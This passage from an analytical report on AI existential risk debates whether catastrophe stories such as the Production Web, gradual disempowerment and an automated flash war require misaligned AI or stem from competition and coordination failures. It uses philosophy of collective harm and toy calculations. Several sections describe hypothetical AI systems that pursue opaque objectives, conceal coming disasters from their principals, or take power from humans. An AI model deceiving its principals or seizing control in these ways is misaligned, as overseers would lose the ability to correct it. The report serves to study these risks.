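In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that giving each person a faithful AI would not solve the problem. Kulveit assumes for illustration that humans now hold 60 per cent of the world's agency, and corporations and states 20 per cent each. If people get AI representatives, corporations and states will get them too, and will be able to pay for stronger ones.

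Kulveit thinks this would be worse than the present, where a large company already hires better lawyers than the person suing it. Today both sides think with human brains, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit a company that can think no better than its best employee. A cheap personal model would have little chance against a company's best model run at full expense. Kulveit also says it is easier to upload Google than to upload you. Corporations now lose a great deal because their knowledge is scattered among people who coordinate badly, but copies of a corporate AI could share everything. The representatives of millions of individuals, each with different aims, would still have to reach agreement.

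None of this requires a disobedient AI. But his division of agency treats a corporation as separate from the people who own it. If shareholders can direct the corporate model and collect its earnings, the corporate share of 20 per cent belongs to humans, and some individuals are losing ground to others. The argument establishes a widening gap between people who have institutions behind them and people who don't. It shows that the owners also lose only if his earlier claim is right that the people in charge lose control of their institutions.

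Kulveit expects personal representatives to help at the margin, but he thinks people also need something like a state that is aligned with empowering its citizens. He expects the weaker side to lose when AI systems of unequal strength bargain with one another. His group tried to study this experimentally but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money, so the prediction remains largely untested.

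### Where preferences come from

The economic replies to the paper assume that people know what they want and will pay for it. Davidson argues that even if AI produces most films, news and conversation, humans with money will decide what succeeds. Few people would pay for culture that promoted human extinction. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

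Kulveit objects that this treats preferences as given, when culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what consumers come to want. He adds that influence doesn't require wealth. He says anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan affect right-wing discussion in the United States, and even Elon Musk's views, although the people behind them have less than a ten-millionth of his fortune.

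An invented example shows why satisfying preferences might be no safeguard (own arithmetic). Suppose 90 per cent of voters oppose letting AI run the courts, and an AI government does whatever the majority wants. If everyday contact with AI reduces the opposing share by a twentieth each year, the opponents lose their majority after 12 years:

0.90 × 0.95¹² ≈ 0.49

The government then hands the courts over to AI. It has obeyed the majority every year, yet nine in ten voters would once have rejected this outcome. Whether it is a loss depends on why voters changed their minds. They may have learned that AI judges are fairer, or they may have been swayed by 12 years with AI companions whose makers profited from their trust.

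Davidson answered that humans will still control how culture shapes them because they will own and control the systems that produce it. A participant who replied for Kulveit asked why people produce clickbait now. Shareholders in a company that floods the internet with clickbait want the income, not necessarily the effect on the public, and the AI that writes it is faithful to them. Each company changes the culture only slightly, so its owners bear little of the damage they do, much like the 10,000 firms that each dropped a safeguard. A reader's own loyal AI could filter out the clickbait if the reader wanted it to, but by then the reader may like it.

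The commenter who raised Voltaire gave a more hopeful reason for doubting the cultural route. Aristocrats read Voltaire, although he attacked their privileges, because he was far wittier than anyone who defended them. Wit was scarce then, but AI could make it abundant. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1 per cent of the content, theirs might be about as engaging as the rest, and people who found it more agreeable would choose it. This argument seems right for audiences that start out wanting to keep control and can pick what they read. It is weaker if their tastes shift while they are choosing, or if a company picks for them.

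Davidson also expected culture to change slowly once people stop dying of old age, since much past change came from one generation replacing another. One commenter replied that old people usually lose influence long before they die, as they leave work and spend less time in the places where culture is made. Automation could make nearly everyone lose influence this way at once. The same commenter compared the growing time people spend with AI to mass immigration, which can change a culture without anybody dying.

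Of the paper's routes to disempowerment, the cultural one depends least on misalignment. An AI system that faithfully gives people what they ask for can change what they ask for later. Deliberately manipulating a user would still count as misalignment with that user, but ordinary influence wouldn't. The economic and political routes lead to total disempowerment only if owners and office-holders lose control of their systems. The cultural route can also affect owners and office-holders, because they read text from the same AI systems and talk to them, as everyone else does. We can only guess how much it would change what they want. Human instincts against dying are strong, as Davidson says, and they put some limit on what people can learn to prefer.

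### Could the loops keep a good state good?

"Gradual Disempowerment" relies on losses of human influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforcing one another. Davidson asked why the effect shouldn't run the other way, since humans start out with money, votes and cultural influence and can use any of them to defend the rest. One of the paper's authors agreed that the three areas are closely connected but thought humans could just as easily lose influence in all of them together.

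A rough calculation with invented numbers helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose AI takes 5 percentage points of human influence in each of three areas. Every loss in one area then causes a further loss in each of the other two in the next round, equal to a fixed fraction of the original loss.

| AI takes 5 points | Spillover to each other area | Result in each area |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.3 | Losses level off at 12.5 points |
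| Once | 0.6 | Humans have nothing left in round 9 |
| Every round | None | Humans have nothing left in round 20 |
| Every round | 0.3 | Humans have nothing left in round 10 |

The loops don't inherently favor disempowerment, because the same spillover would spread a gain if humans gained 5 points somewhere. With a spillover below 0.5, the effects of a single setback fade, and only continued pressure fully disempowers humans. The loops then speed up disempowerment but don't cause it. With a spillover above 0.5, one setback is enough to disempower humans, which would make the good state Davidson describes very fragile.

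The paper's argument therefore requires either very strong feedback loops or steady pressure in one direction. The end of wages would be a large shock, but it happens only once, and owners of capital can survive it if their AI invests faithfully. Misaligned AI that kept diverting resources to itself would apply steady pressure, as would a culture in which people grew a little more willing each year to hand things over. Davidson granted that ordinary competition might shift culture in this direction without any prior economic loss. He thought the argument then depended on competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI, which he found easier to believe than the interaction among three areas. If the AI never sought power, he wasn't sure how worried to be.

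His question also assumes that the three areas are already in good order. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this. It argues that collective reasoning is already declining and institutions are already unable to correct themselves, and that these problems will make dependence on AI deeper and harder to reverse. If so, some of the downward pressure predates AI and would continue even if every AI system were faithful. Faithful AI might also help repair those institutions. One defender of the paper agreed that it could, but expected competition to leave too little incentive to use it that way, particularly within a few years.

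Davidson would leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, since a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond. That is reasonable for an economic loss, which people can measure while they still want to reverse it, but a cultural loss may change whether they want to. Duvenaud has called gradual disempowerment "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem", on the grounds that AI aligned with a person or organisation would at some point start working on it for them. However, the AI would do so only while that person or organisation still cared about solving the problem.

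## Must someone have chosen harm?

People who no longer care whether humans stay in charge may never wish anyone ill, and indifference alone is not enough to show misuse. According to the misuse half of the objection, principals who hear an honest warning and let their AI systems carry on have chosen the catastrophe. Whether that judgment is fair depends on what they wanted, what they knew, and whether refusing would have changed anything.

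### From malice to ignorance

*TASRA* classifies many harms by the state of mind of the people who created the AI. Its decision tree branches on whether they expected a major effect on society, then on whether they expected a substantial risk, and then on whether they meant to hurt anyone. The table lists *TASRA*'s types alongside four cases that do not come from the paper.

| State of mind | Example | Nearest type in *TASRA* |
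|---|---|---|
| Aims at harm | A terrorist group builds an AI to kill people | Criminal weaponization |
| Foresees harm and accepts it | A board drains the aquifer after its system has warned it | Willful indifference |
| Takes a small risk with others' lives | A firm drops one safeguard among thousands | Worse than expected |
| Could not have known | Researchers publish an algorithm that firms later build into the Production Web | Bigger than expected |

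"Misuse" plainly fits the terrorists. It fits the board less well, because the board doesn't intend the thirst that results from its instruction. Shah and colleagues describe the misuser as an adversary who acts against the developer's intent, and a developer who sold the system to run plants might not object to how the board used it.

"Misuse" stops being the natural word when someone takes only a small risk. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and nobody calls that misusing a car. A drunk driver is reckless because the risk is large and he has no good reason to take it. Someone who could not have known about the danger is even further from misuse than the ordinary driver.

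Honest AI advisers would leave fewer people unaware of the risk. Once the systems have warned everyone, as step 4 of the critic's argument assumes, people who carry on are either accepting the harm or gambling that it won't happen. This only partly supports the critic, because a warning doesn't give a board the power to stop its rivals.

*TASRA* includes questions about intent only in the branch of its decision tree where one unified group is accountable for the technology, so the tree can't be used to determine whether anyone in the Production Web story chose harm.

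### Bob's business

In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), Katja Grace imagines a man called Bob deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle otherwise. He suspects that if this sort of thing continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys it without hesitation, much as firms run petrol vehicles even when the people involved expect climate change to be catastrophic in the distant future. The systems' only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed on paper, and they eventually use all the resources in the universe on thriving 21st-century businesses.

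Grace calls a bad outcome misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it but it happened through error. She finds that all three labels fit. The values that win are the AI's, which suggests misalignment. Bob preferred this outcome to a long human future in which his business did worse, which sounds like misuse. The technology's makers, or the legislators, may have left the decision to Bob by accident. Grace concludes that tracing an outcome to one party's values may make no sense, because outcomes come from many interacting choices, and she thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

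The story is consistent with claim (a), since it contains a misaligned AI and, on Grace's reading, a misuser. It is a better argument against (b), because neither fault alone would have caused the outcome, and lawmakers could have prevented it without correcting either.

Bob's purchase alone doesn't show whether he is a misuser. One purchase hardly affects the distant future, so he is choosing between a good business and a bad one, and the world will be much the same either way. Suppose someone offers him an enforceable ban that applies to every business. If he refuses because he wants the profits, he does prefer them to humanity's future, as Grace supposes, and "misuse" is a fair description, if slightly strained. If he is relieved to sign, he was buying the system only because his competitors were, and the fault lies in the failure to agree on a ban.

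### Two cultures and a hundred good years

In Critch's story of two rival cultures, from the 2021 exchange, members of the subculture that puts efficient business ahead of human values would probably refuse to sign. Critch conceded that these people are "misaligned with preserving the existence of humanity", while their technology is aligned with them. He also said the subculture has an incentive to trick other people into thinking it won't take over the world. People who lie about that presumably know that others would object, so the critic has a good case for calling them misusers.

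The case is much weaker against everybody else. The leaders of the second culture give way because they fear being dominated, and they would presumably welcome a ban. Critch also says that each step the subculture takes looks good for its host institution when considered alone, so it passes as aligned. A manager who approves one of these steps sees a profitable decision. The people in Critch's story therefore fall at several points on the scale.

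David Krueger, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, proposed the bargain in which leaders get a hundred good years before their AI takes over. He argues that circumstances can force people to trade the long term against the short term, and that people favour selfish, short-term aims.

Ordinary impatience would be enough to make the bargain attractive. For a leader who discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, everything after year 100 makes up only about 5 per cent of the value of ruling for ever:

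1.03⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

He would take the bargain if it made each of the first hundred years about 5.5 per cent better (own arithmetic). The harm falls mostly on people alive after those hundred years. He foresees and accepts it but doesn't aim at it.

Each acceptance makes it harder for other leaders to refuse, so those who accept early, just to become richer, have chosen the outcome more freely than those who accept later to survive. The later ones might sign a ban if offered one. Krueger doubts that leaders would easily agree on a ban, because there is usually no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation.

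He also worries that people might deliberately build AI that seeks power and hand power over to it, even if they knew how to build AI that doesn't. Someone who does this because he wants AI to replace humanity is aiming at what almost everyone else would call the catastrophe, so "misuse" fits him well, even if he believes the result is good. Someone who builds such a system to win a market or a war is more like the board that drained the aquifer. In both cases, the maker asked for a system that seeks power, so its power-seeking is not a failure of alignment, at least until the system turns against him.

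### When a few people end up with everything

According to Davidson's dilemma, a convincing story without misaligned AI ends with a few humans in power. That ending doesn't require anyone to misuse AI. Suppose two groups each own half of the world's capital and reinvest everything they earn. If one group earns 10 per cent a year and the other 8, the first will own 99 per cent after about 250 years. In a much faster economy, with returns of 40 and 20 per cent, this takes about 30 years (own arithmetic). Nobody has to threaten, cheat or seize anything. Even if the richer group foresees this outcome, earning a better return on its savings isn't misuse in any ordinary sense.

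The winners do face a choice once they own nearly everything, because other people then depend on them. In the 2025 debate, one participant expected most people to end up competing with beings that are more productive and multiply far more easily. Oligarchs or states could keep humanity alive with a small part of their wealth, but this participant expected each of them to find some form of successionism more appealing than letting humans in their current form keep using substantial resources.

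Davidson replied that keeping everyone alive would cost very little, even if each person had eight children. If he is right, owners who let people die would save very little, and their choice would be hard to describe as anything but accepting mass death. Another exchange in the same debate gives some reason to worry about the owners' goodwill. Even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, but those governments needed people to work.

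This catastrophe also differs from the one in the Production Web, where board members suffocate along with everyone else. If a hundred owners remain in control, they could still reverse what has happened, whereas nobody can in Critch's story. The difference may matter little to the people left out, who could die, or live comfortably but permanently lose any say in how the world is run. To show that such a story depends on misuse, the critic has to explain what the owners did to reach that position or what they refused to do afterwards.

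### Does a joint harm need a wrongdoer?

A critic could argue that even if there is no villain, everyone who contributes to a catastrophe acts wrongly, however small the contribution. Philosophers have debated this at length, and much of the debate goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His best-known case is the harmless torturers. In Pearson's retelling, each torturer used to beat one prisoner but now flicks a switch that gives each of 1,000 prisoners a thousandth of that pain. Once every torturer has flicked his switch, the prisoners suffer as much as before, though no torturer has done much to any one of them.

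Parfit argued that an effect can matter even if no one can notice it. He imagined 1,000 altruists, each with a pint of water, and 1,000 wounded, terribly thirsty men in the desert. The altruists pour their pints into a cart, and the men share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose the men can't notice an addition that small once they have a tenth of a pint each, and that their pain can't change without their noticing. Then none of the next 900 pints relieves anyone's thirst, and a man who drinks a full pint is no better off than one who drinks a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so benefits too small to notice must be real, and the same goes for harms.

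Parfit similarly argued that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Suppose a country has 100 reactors, each with 1,000 parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any given day. The chance of at least one such failure within ten days is about 63 per cent (own arithmetic).

The same reasoning implies that the 10,000 firms that each dropped a safeguard acted wrongly. A firm that adds 0.001 percentage points to the risk of killing eight billion people causes about 80,000 deaths on average. A board that knew this and went ahead for a modest gain would be acting very wrongly, even though its decision would almost certainly hurt no one. So taking a small risk with others' lives can be wrong even if "misuse" may be an unnatural word for it.

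Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, extends this approach to cases where each act seems to make no difference. In one, thousands of factories release a poison from chimneys so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. A single molecule seems harmless, but together the factories make many people ill. Kagan argues that the individual act does make a difference, so we can condemn it for its results.

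*Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) explains how this works when there is a threshold. Suppose a shop orders chickens N at a time. A customer who buys one has a 1 in N chance of triggering an order for N more, so on average each purchase leads to the death of one chicken.

Kagan rejects dividing the total harm by the number of participants and blaming each for an equal share, although doing so would help the critic. Belonging to a group that causes harm doesn't show that one's own act caused any. So the critic can't infer each participant's guilt from the size of a catastrophe, and has to say what each act changed or risked.

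Suppose 10,000 automated firms are using up the oxygen, 6,000 would be enough to exhaust it, and everyone knows that all the others will continue. A single firm that stops has practically no chance of saving anyone. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* argues against Kagan, Parfit and others who appeal to expected consequences in cases like this. For climate change, Galvin and Harris (2014) also reject both Kagan's approach and an argument based on the rights of the world's poor. They conclude that moral philosophy needs a better account of individuals' obligations, not that individuals have none.

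Parfit's 1984 book offers another way to blame the firms. If two men shoot someone at the same moment and either shot would have killed the victim, neither man made a difference, but both acted wrongly because together they harmed him. Parfit identified the guilty group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the oxygen case, any 4,001 of the 10,000 firms would form such a group, so there is no unique smallest group to blame. Parfit saw that such cases needed a further principle.

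He later withdrew the whole appeal to what people do together. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a rough and unpublished draft, says that two people can each act rightly while together they act wrongly. Suppose two countries keep their missiles on hair trigger. Both would be safer if neither did, but if only one of them stood down, war would become more likely. Each is then right to stay on alert as long as the other does, even though together they could have done better. Parfit adds that only individuals can deserve blame, so if each of them is blameless, the pair is blameless too. (He thought that people who shared an aim, and knew that they did, would normally manage to choose the better outcome. Hostile governments can't count on that.)

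Neither version of his view condemns people who could not have known. In the 1984 book, the principle that everyone should pour in their water applies only if each of them knows the facts. The 1988 draft gives the example of Hitler's parents, who deserve no blame for having a child because they could not have known how terribly it would turn out. The researchers who published the algorithm behind the Production Web may be in the same position.

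These arguments partly support the critic. People who knowingly add even a tiny risk of extinction usually act wrongly, and there may be thousands of such people. But a catastrophe could still happen without anyone being to blame, if the participants could not have known about the risk or if none of them could have improved matters alone.

### Many hands

It can also be hard to tell whether anyone chose harm. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions under which accountability for AI is impossible. In one, so many teams and levels of management share responsibility that nobody in the organisation is answerable. AI agents can make this worse by creating further agents, and language models can train one another, so the chain of accountability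 keeps changing.

People also shift blame on purpose, which *No One to Blame* lists separately, so failing to identify a culprit doesn't prove that nobody chose harm. *TASRA* describes a fictional technology company, X-corp, whose automated testing learns to win users by getting them to cause one another problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the product benefits its users, but the time never seems right to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because the system is too opaque to analyse. Somebody at X-corp still heard the complaints and decided to carry on, even if no auditor could identify that person.

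Even if every board in the Production Web had acted wrongly, misuse wouldn't be a useful description of the danger. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from other risks because it needs different remedies. These mostly aim to keep dangerous capabilities from people who mean harm, such as by vetting users, watching for suspicious requests and securing the model against theft. But respectable firms like those in the Production Web would pass the vetting, and their requests would look like ordinary business.

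The risk would still be structural by their definition, because correcting one board out of thousands would not have prevented the harm. They say such risks often need new norms or institutions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly consider good governance especially important for preventing people from misusing aligned AGI. A law that fined every firm for dropping its safeguard would punish wrongdoing and remove the competitive reason for it. Lawmakers could pass it without first deciding whether the boards were misusing their systems or were forced by competition to drop the safeguards.

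## Can a catastrophe that passes through a faulty AI still be structural?

Such a law could also help if the firms' AI systems were misaligned, because firms under less pressure could take the time to check them. So even if the critic is right that every one of these stories contains a misaligned system, the danger might still be structural, since a catastrophe can require both a misaligned system and pressure on the firms.

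Rohin Shah took roughly this view in 2021, when he compared Critch's Production Web with the similar story that Christiano published soon afterwards. Critch had presented his story mainly as a failure of coordination, and Christiano his as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought both failures made both stories much more plausible. He would no longer find the stories very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe. Critch agreed with this assessment.

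In the Production Web, it would help a great deal to make the executives faithful or to enable the boards to coordinate. Faithful executives would warn their boards and work to keep people supplied with water and air. If the executives stayed unfaithful but the boards could coordinate, every firm could slow down together, keep its check-ins and shut down systems that misbehaved. Shah was judging how plausible the stories were, so he didn't claim that either change would make the disaster impossible.

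Another participant doubted that coordination could work for long while the systems stayed faulty. He described a possible steady state, "AI Safety via Constant Vigilance", in which AI systems honestly maximise some measure of profit or approval without plotting against anyone, and strong institutions and close monitoring keep the harm in check. He took Christiano's story as a counterexample, because people in it try this and it works only for a while. If he is right, people would have to agree not to deploy such systems at all, because better monitoring would not be enough.

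### Does competition absorb misalignment too?

That kind of agreement would prevent most misalignment catastrophes, including the ones that critics of structural risk find most convincing. Krueger (2023) makes this point in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, using the stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone. In these stories, AI developers race one another, and teams that should know better talk themselves into cutting corners on safety. Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk (x-risk) from AI is structural, and compares it to climate change.

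The critic classes the Production Web as misalignment because it needs misaligned systems. By the same reasoning, Krueger could class Yudkowsky's stories as structural if they need developers who can't agree to wait. Because this reasoning can be used to move stories from either category into the other, it doesn't show that one of the categories is redundant.

In the comments, Krueger said that people who coordinated well could forgo dangerous AI more or less indefinitely. He thought "never build it" would be easier to agree on than "don't build it until it is safe". Steven Byrnes thought people might be able to delay such AI for a while, but not forever. If Byrnes is right, coordination alone can only delay the danger, and somebody eventually has to solve alignment. But the delay could still give people the time they need to solve it.

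The critic needs a rule that lets a fault in the AI override other causes, but not the reverse. Rob Bensinger suggested one in a comment on Krueger's post, though he was distinguishing accidents from misuse. If someone tried to use AI to become a dictator but failed to align it, Bensinger would call the result an accident, because the person's aims make no difference if the AI won't carry them out. A kind-hearted developer who made the same technical mistake would get much the same result.

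This is a good reason to count misuse under misalignment in that case. The same reasoning applies to competition only if the misaligned AI would have caused the same disaster without any competition. That is plausible for a system that can overpower everyone within days of someone switching it on. It is much less plausible for the Production Web, where firms need years to become indispensable and boards stop checking because their rivals have stopped. A monopolist with the same software would have more time to notice the trouble and less to lose by acting on it.

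Competition can also determine how far a fault spreads. Critch mentions tight coupling, an idea that the sociologist Charles Perrow popularised in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on one another so closely that a failure in one quickly causes failures in others. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* adds that building such a system is itself a robust agent-agnostic process, because people often respond to the problems of tight coupling by adding more of it.

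Suppose ten automated firms supply a city, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year (own arithmetic). If the firms fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. If they are so tightly coupled that any one failure brings down the rest, the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Neither city would lose its supplies if the software never failed. But each firm's software is equally reliable in both cities, so the software alone can't explain why one city is in danger and the other is practically safe.

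### How much credit does each cause deserve?

Sam Clarke, who wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone, later questioned its categories in a comment under the post. He wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or bad incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. One could name each risk after what it is "mostly" due to, but he thought it was pretty unclear what "mostly" means.

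During the 2021 exchange, Critch had suggested defining it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among the contributors. For a catastrophe, each cause's share is the average amount it raises the risk when the causes are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

The table does this for two invented cases (own arithmetic). "Structure" means competition without coordination. In both cases, misalignment and structure together always lead to catastrophe, and structure alone never does. The only difference is that misalignment alone causes no harm in case A but causes a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time in case B.

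| Order of arrival | Case A: misalignment adds | Case A: structure adds | Case B: misalignment adds | Case B: structure adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, then structure | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Structure, then misalignment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Case A matches a strict reading of Shah's view, in which harm needs both failures, so each gets half the credit. Case B is closer to what a critic might believe, where a misaligned AI is dangerous even in a cooperative world. Although structure does no harm alone in Case B, it still gets 0.3 of the credit.

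In general, let *m* be the chance of catastrophe from misalignment alone and *s* the chance from structure alone, and keep the assumption that both together always cause one. Misalignment's share is then (1 + *m* − *s*)/2, which is more than half whenever *m* is greater than *s*. This gives claim (b) a definite meaning. Misalignment is the main cause if misaligned AI in a cooperative world is more dangerous than aligned AI in a competitive one. The two sides can argue about whether this is so without first agreeing on a label.

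The shares are less conclusive than they seem, partly because they depend on how someone lists the causes. Suppose a critic splits misalignment into misaligned systems at the firms and misaligned advisers in the government, and the catastrophe needs both as well as competition. The Shapley value now gives each of the three causes a third, so misalignment's total rises from a half to two-thirds even though the danger hasn't changed. A defender of structural risk could get the opposite result by instead splitting competition into competition among firms and competition among states.

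The shares also depend on what removing a cause means. A world without competition could have a monopolist, an enforced treaty, or rivals who are slightly less hurried. Misaligned AI would be more dangerous in some of these worlds than in others, so *m* has no single value. Nobody has measured *m* or *s* for any of them.

Nor can the shares tell anyone which cause to tackle, because they leave out how hard each would be to remove. Shah and Critch agreed that the stories needed both failures, and still disagreed about which kind of technical research was more valuable. (They did agree that a researcher's own interests probably matter more than the difference.)

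In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone consider it reasonable to ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk. They also suggest asking how much changing people's incentives would reduce that risk compared with other interventions. The second question is usually more useful, because answering it doesn't require assigning each cause a share of the risk.

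Another problem is that the Shapley calculation treats the causes as if each could occur without the others. If misaligned systems exist because of competition, misalignment without competition might hardly ever occur.

### What if alignment exists but nobody pays for it?

Krueger described such a case in his 2025 exchange with Davidson, and it is probably the hardest one for the critic. Researchers find an alignment method that works, but aligned systems perform much worse than unaligned ones. Competition keeps people from adopting the method, so the world fills with misaligned AI even though everybody knows how to avoid it. Krueger expects such extreme trade-offs between safety and performance.

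Krueger's talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023) gives two reasons to expect too little spending on safety. First, safety is expensive. For instance, keeping a human involved in decisions becomes very hard and costly. Second, protection against extinction is a common good, so each company has the same reason to underspend as the 10,000 firms that dropped their safeguards.

In a hypothetical industry, each unit costs 100 to make with unaligned AI and sells for 105 (own arithmetic). Aligned AI raises the cost to 110. A firm that adopts it alone loses 5 on every unit and soon closes. If a law requires every firm to adopt it, the price can rise to 115 and they can all earn 5 per unit again, as long as buyers still want the product and can't import it from somewhere without the law.

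Better research could also help, but it might not be enough. If it reduces the extra cost of alignment from 10 to 2, the careful firm earns 3 per unit at the old price. Its rivals can then cut the price to 101 and still make a profit, while the careful firm loses 1 per unit. Without a law, the careful firm is secure only if alignment adds no cost or customers are willing to pay for it.

On these assumptions, claim (a) holds because the catastrophe involves misaligned systems. Claim (b) is hard to defend, since the technical problem has been solved and nobody uses the solution because of competition. Claim (c) depends on what "fixing misalignment" means. A working method isn't enough here, and getting every firm to use it requires dealing with the competition.

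#### Wouldn't owners want aligned AI anyway?

The best reply to Krueger is that alignment is partly a private good. The owner of an aligned AI benefits directly because the AI does what the owner wants, whereas a filter on a factory's chimney benefits the neighbours. Christiano similarly noted in 2021 that less reliably aligned systems end up harming the firms' own shareholders. He thought this fitted badly with Critch's earlier view that companies deploying a technology care about reliability above almost everything else. Critch replied that, under his lower bar for deployment, a system need only serve its own stakeholders.

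Critch also said he would value extra alignment research more if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story *are* trying, and failing. The difference matters for the objection. The obstacle is technical if companies would gladly use aligned AI but nobody can build it, and competitive if somebody can build it but the companies would fall too far behind if they used it. Critch's boards are closer to the second situation, because they have a way to keep their executives faithful but give it up to save time.

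Owners are most likely to give up alignment when the danger to them is uncertain or a long way off. The defender of the gradual disempowerment paper who proposed the two-team model gave a good example. An aligned AI might tell its owner that it can build a successor that would win the competition but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. The owner could accept. If every aligned successor makes the same offer and every owner accepts, the chance that the seventh successor is aligned is

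0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

The last system in the series may well be misaligned, but the aligned systems before it told the truth and did what their owners asked. An owner without rivals would have had much less reason to accept the first offer.

The same person expected a cost to remain even if alignment itself were free. A careful owner would still need strong evidence that a system is aligned before trusting it, and that evidence may be extremely expensive. An owner who skips the tests saves that money and moves sooner. Some owners who do this will happen to have aligned systems, but if skipping tests gives owners a competitive advantage, an owner with a misaligned system will eventually gain that advantage too.

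Ryan Greenblatt thought the main disagreement was about how long a careful group would have to keep giving up resources to align its AI. He expected a one-off loss to be enough, because AI that is aligned, or nearly so, can help to align the next system. The defender seemed to expect the losses to continue. If a careful group and its rival start level and otherwise grow at the same rate, a single loss of 10 per cent leaves the careful group with 90 per cent of its rival's resources. Losing 10 per cent relative to the rival every year leaves it with about 35 per cent after ten years (own arithmetic).

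Greenblatt found it at least somewhat plausible that too little cooperation would lead people to race to build misaligned AI and hand power to it, and that the AI would then disempower everyone. But he objected to calling this gradual disempowerment. Labeling it misalignment classifies the risk by the last step in its causal chain, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained in 2019 that people tend to do.

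Competition doesn't necessarily stop companies from investing in alignment. Critch counts a race to the bottom on safety standards as one of his robust processes, since a company that keeps its standards falls behind. But he also cites policy research on historical races to the top, and says competition is likely to work differently in different industries. Spending on safety can be profitable if customers avoid a company after one bad failure.

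#### Two repairs that each remove most of the risk

Carl Shulman agreed with part of the structural account, but his conclusion favours the critic. He called competitive pressure the main reason that people would give inadequately aligned systems "long enough leashes to bring catastrophe". For instance, he imagined that one party might release rogue AI that beats its competitors because nobody accepted the alignment tax. He still expected reasonably effective alignment to remove most of the risk.

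These two views are consistent. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if systems are poorly aligned and competition is fierce. Either good alignment or an end to the competition would by itself reduce the risk to 2 per cent, a cut of 80 per cent. The two cuts add up to 160 per cent because most of the risk requires both causes, so it is counted twice. If there is no risk when both causes are absent, the Shapley value attributes half the risk to each cause.

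The equal figures are only an illustration, since Shulman didn't say that ending competition would remove as much risk as good alignment would. But they show that most of the risk could be structural even if alignment would remove most of it. His conclusion also depends on people using the alignment methods. In Krueger's case they don't, and the methods remove none of the risk until somebody changes the incentives or makes them less burdensome to use.

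### When is the objection true by definition?

Sammy Martin, another participant in the 2021 discussion, observed that any AI catastrophe in a sense implies misalignment. If AI brings about something terrible, it has evidently not done what people wanted, so at least some of the individual systems must have been misaligned in that sense.

A bad joint result doesn't prove that any part is faulty. The two self-driving cars that both chose the motorway are a small example. Although he may have been wrong about the parts in his own story, Critch thought the Production Web as a whole was misaligned with human culture while each part was aligned well enough with the people who dealt with it that they let it keep running.

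Martin also considered how the systems in the Production Web behave, not just how the story ends, and pointed out that they were at least partly deceiving people. He concluded that multipolar failure requires a special kind of intent misalignment, which people might neglect because it is hard to catch or because they profit from not fixing it. He thought there was a separate multi-agent problem only if the methods meant to align a single AI would fail to prevent these cases.

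The table shows whether the AI systems in each of the three stories meet the three standards of "aligned" given at the start of the report. It covers only the misalignment half of the objection, so a critic may still find misuse where the AI systems are aligned.

| Story | Approval: does the principal approve each decision? | Intent: is the system trying to do what its principal wants? | Outcome: does the result serve humanity's considered interests? |
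|---|---|---|---|
| Production Web, as published in 2021 | Largely, while the boards consent | No | No |
| Flash war | Yes, if leaders approved automatic retaliation | Nothing in the story suggests otherwise | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Often, if people approve each handover | Depends on the version and on who the principal is | No, if people would reject the result on reflection |
| Objection that the story needs misalignment | Fails | Succeeds for the Production Web, fails for the flash war, and is open for gradual disempowerment | True by definition |

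The approval standard becomes easier to satisfy as people lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI could weaken explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, which are among the main ways people give or refuse approval. A system could have everyone's formal consent largely because refusing no longer achieves anything.

The answer depends on the details of the story only under the intent standard. The AI systems in the Production Web fail that standard because of their opaque objectives and concealment, while the broken detector in the flash war is not evidence of what a system is trying to do. In gradual disempowerment, an AI that hides a coming disaster from its user fails, but one that faithfully supplies the culture people ask for may pass.

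In a comment on Krueger's post, Byrnes gave a different example of a war, in which neither side's AI malfunctions. The generals of two countries each tell their AI to win, even if this means killing the other side's people and some bystanders. Both systems obey, and together they kill everyone. Byrnes didn't class this as misuse or as behaviour that the designers never intended. Krueger thought it would be odd to say the designers intended human extinction, and suggested that intentions are best seen as incomplete specifications.

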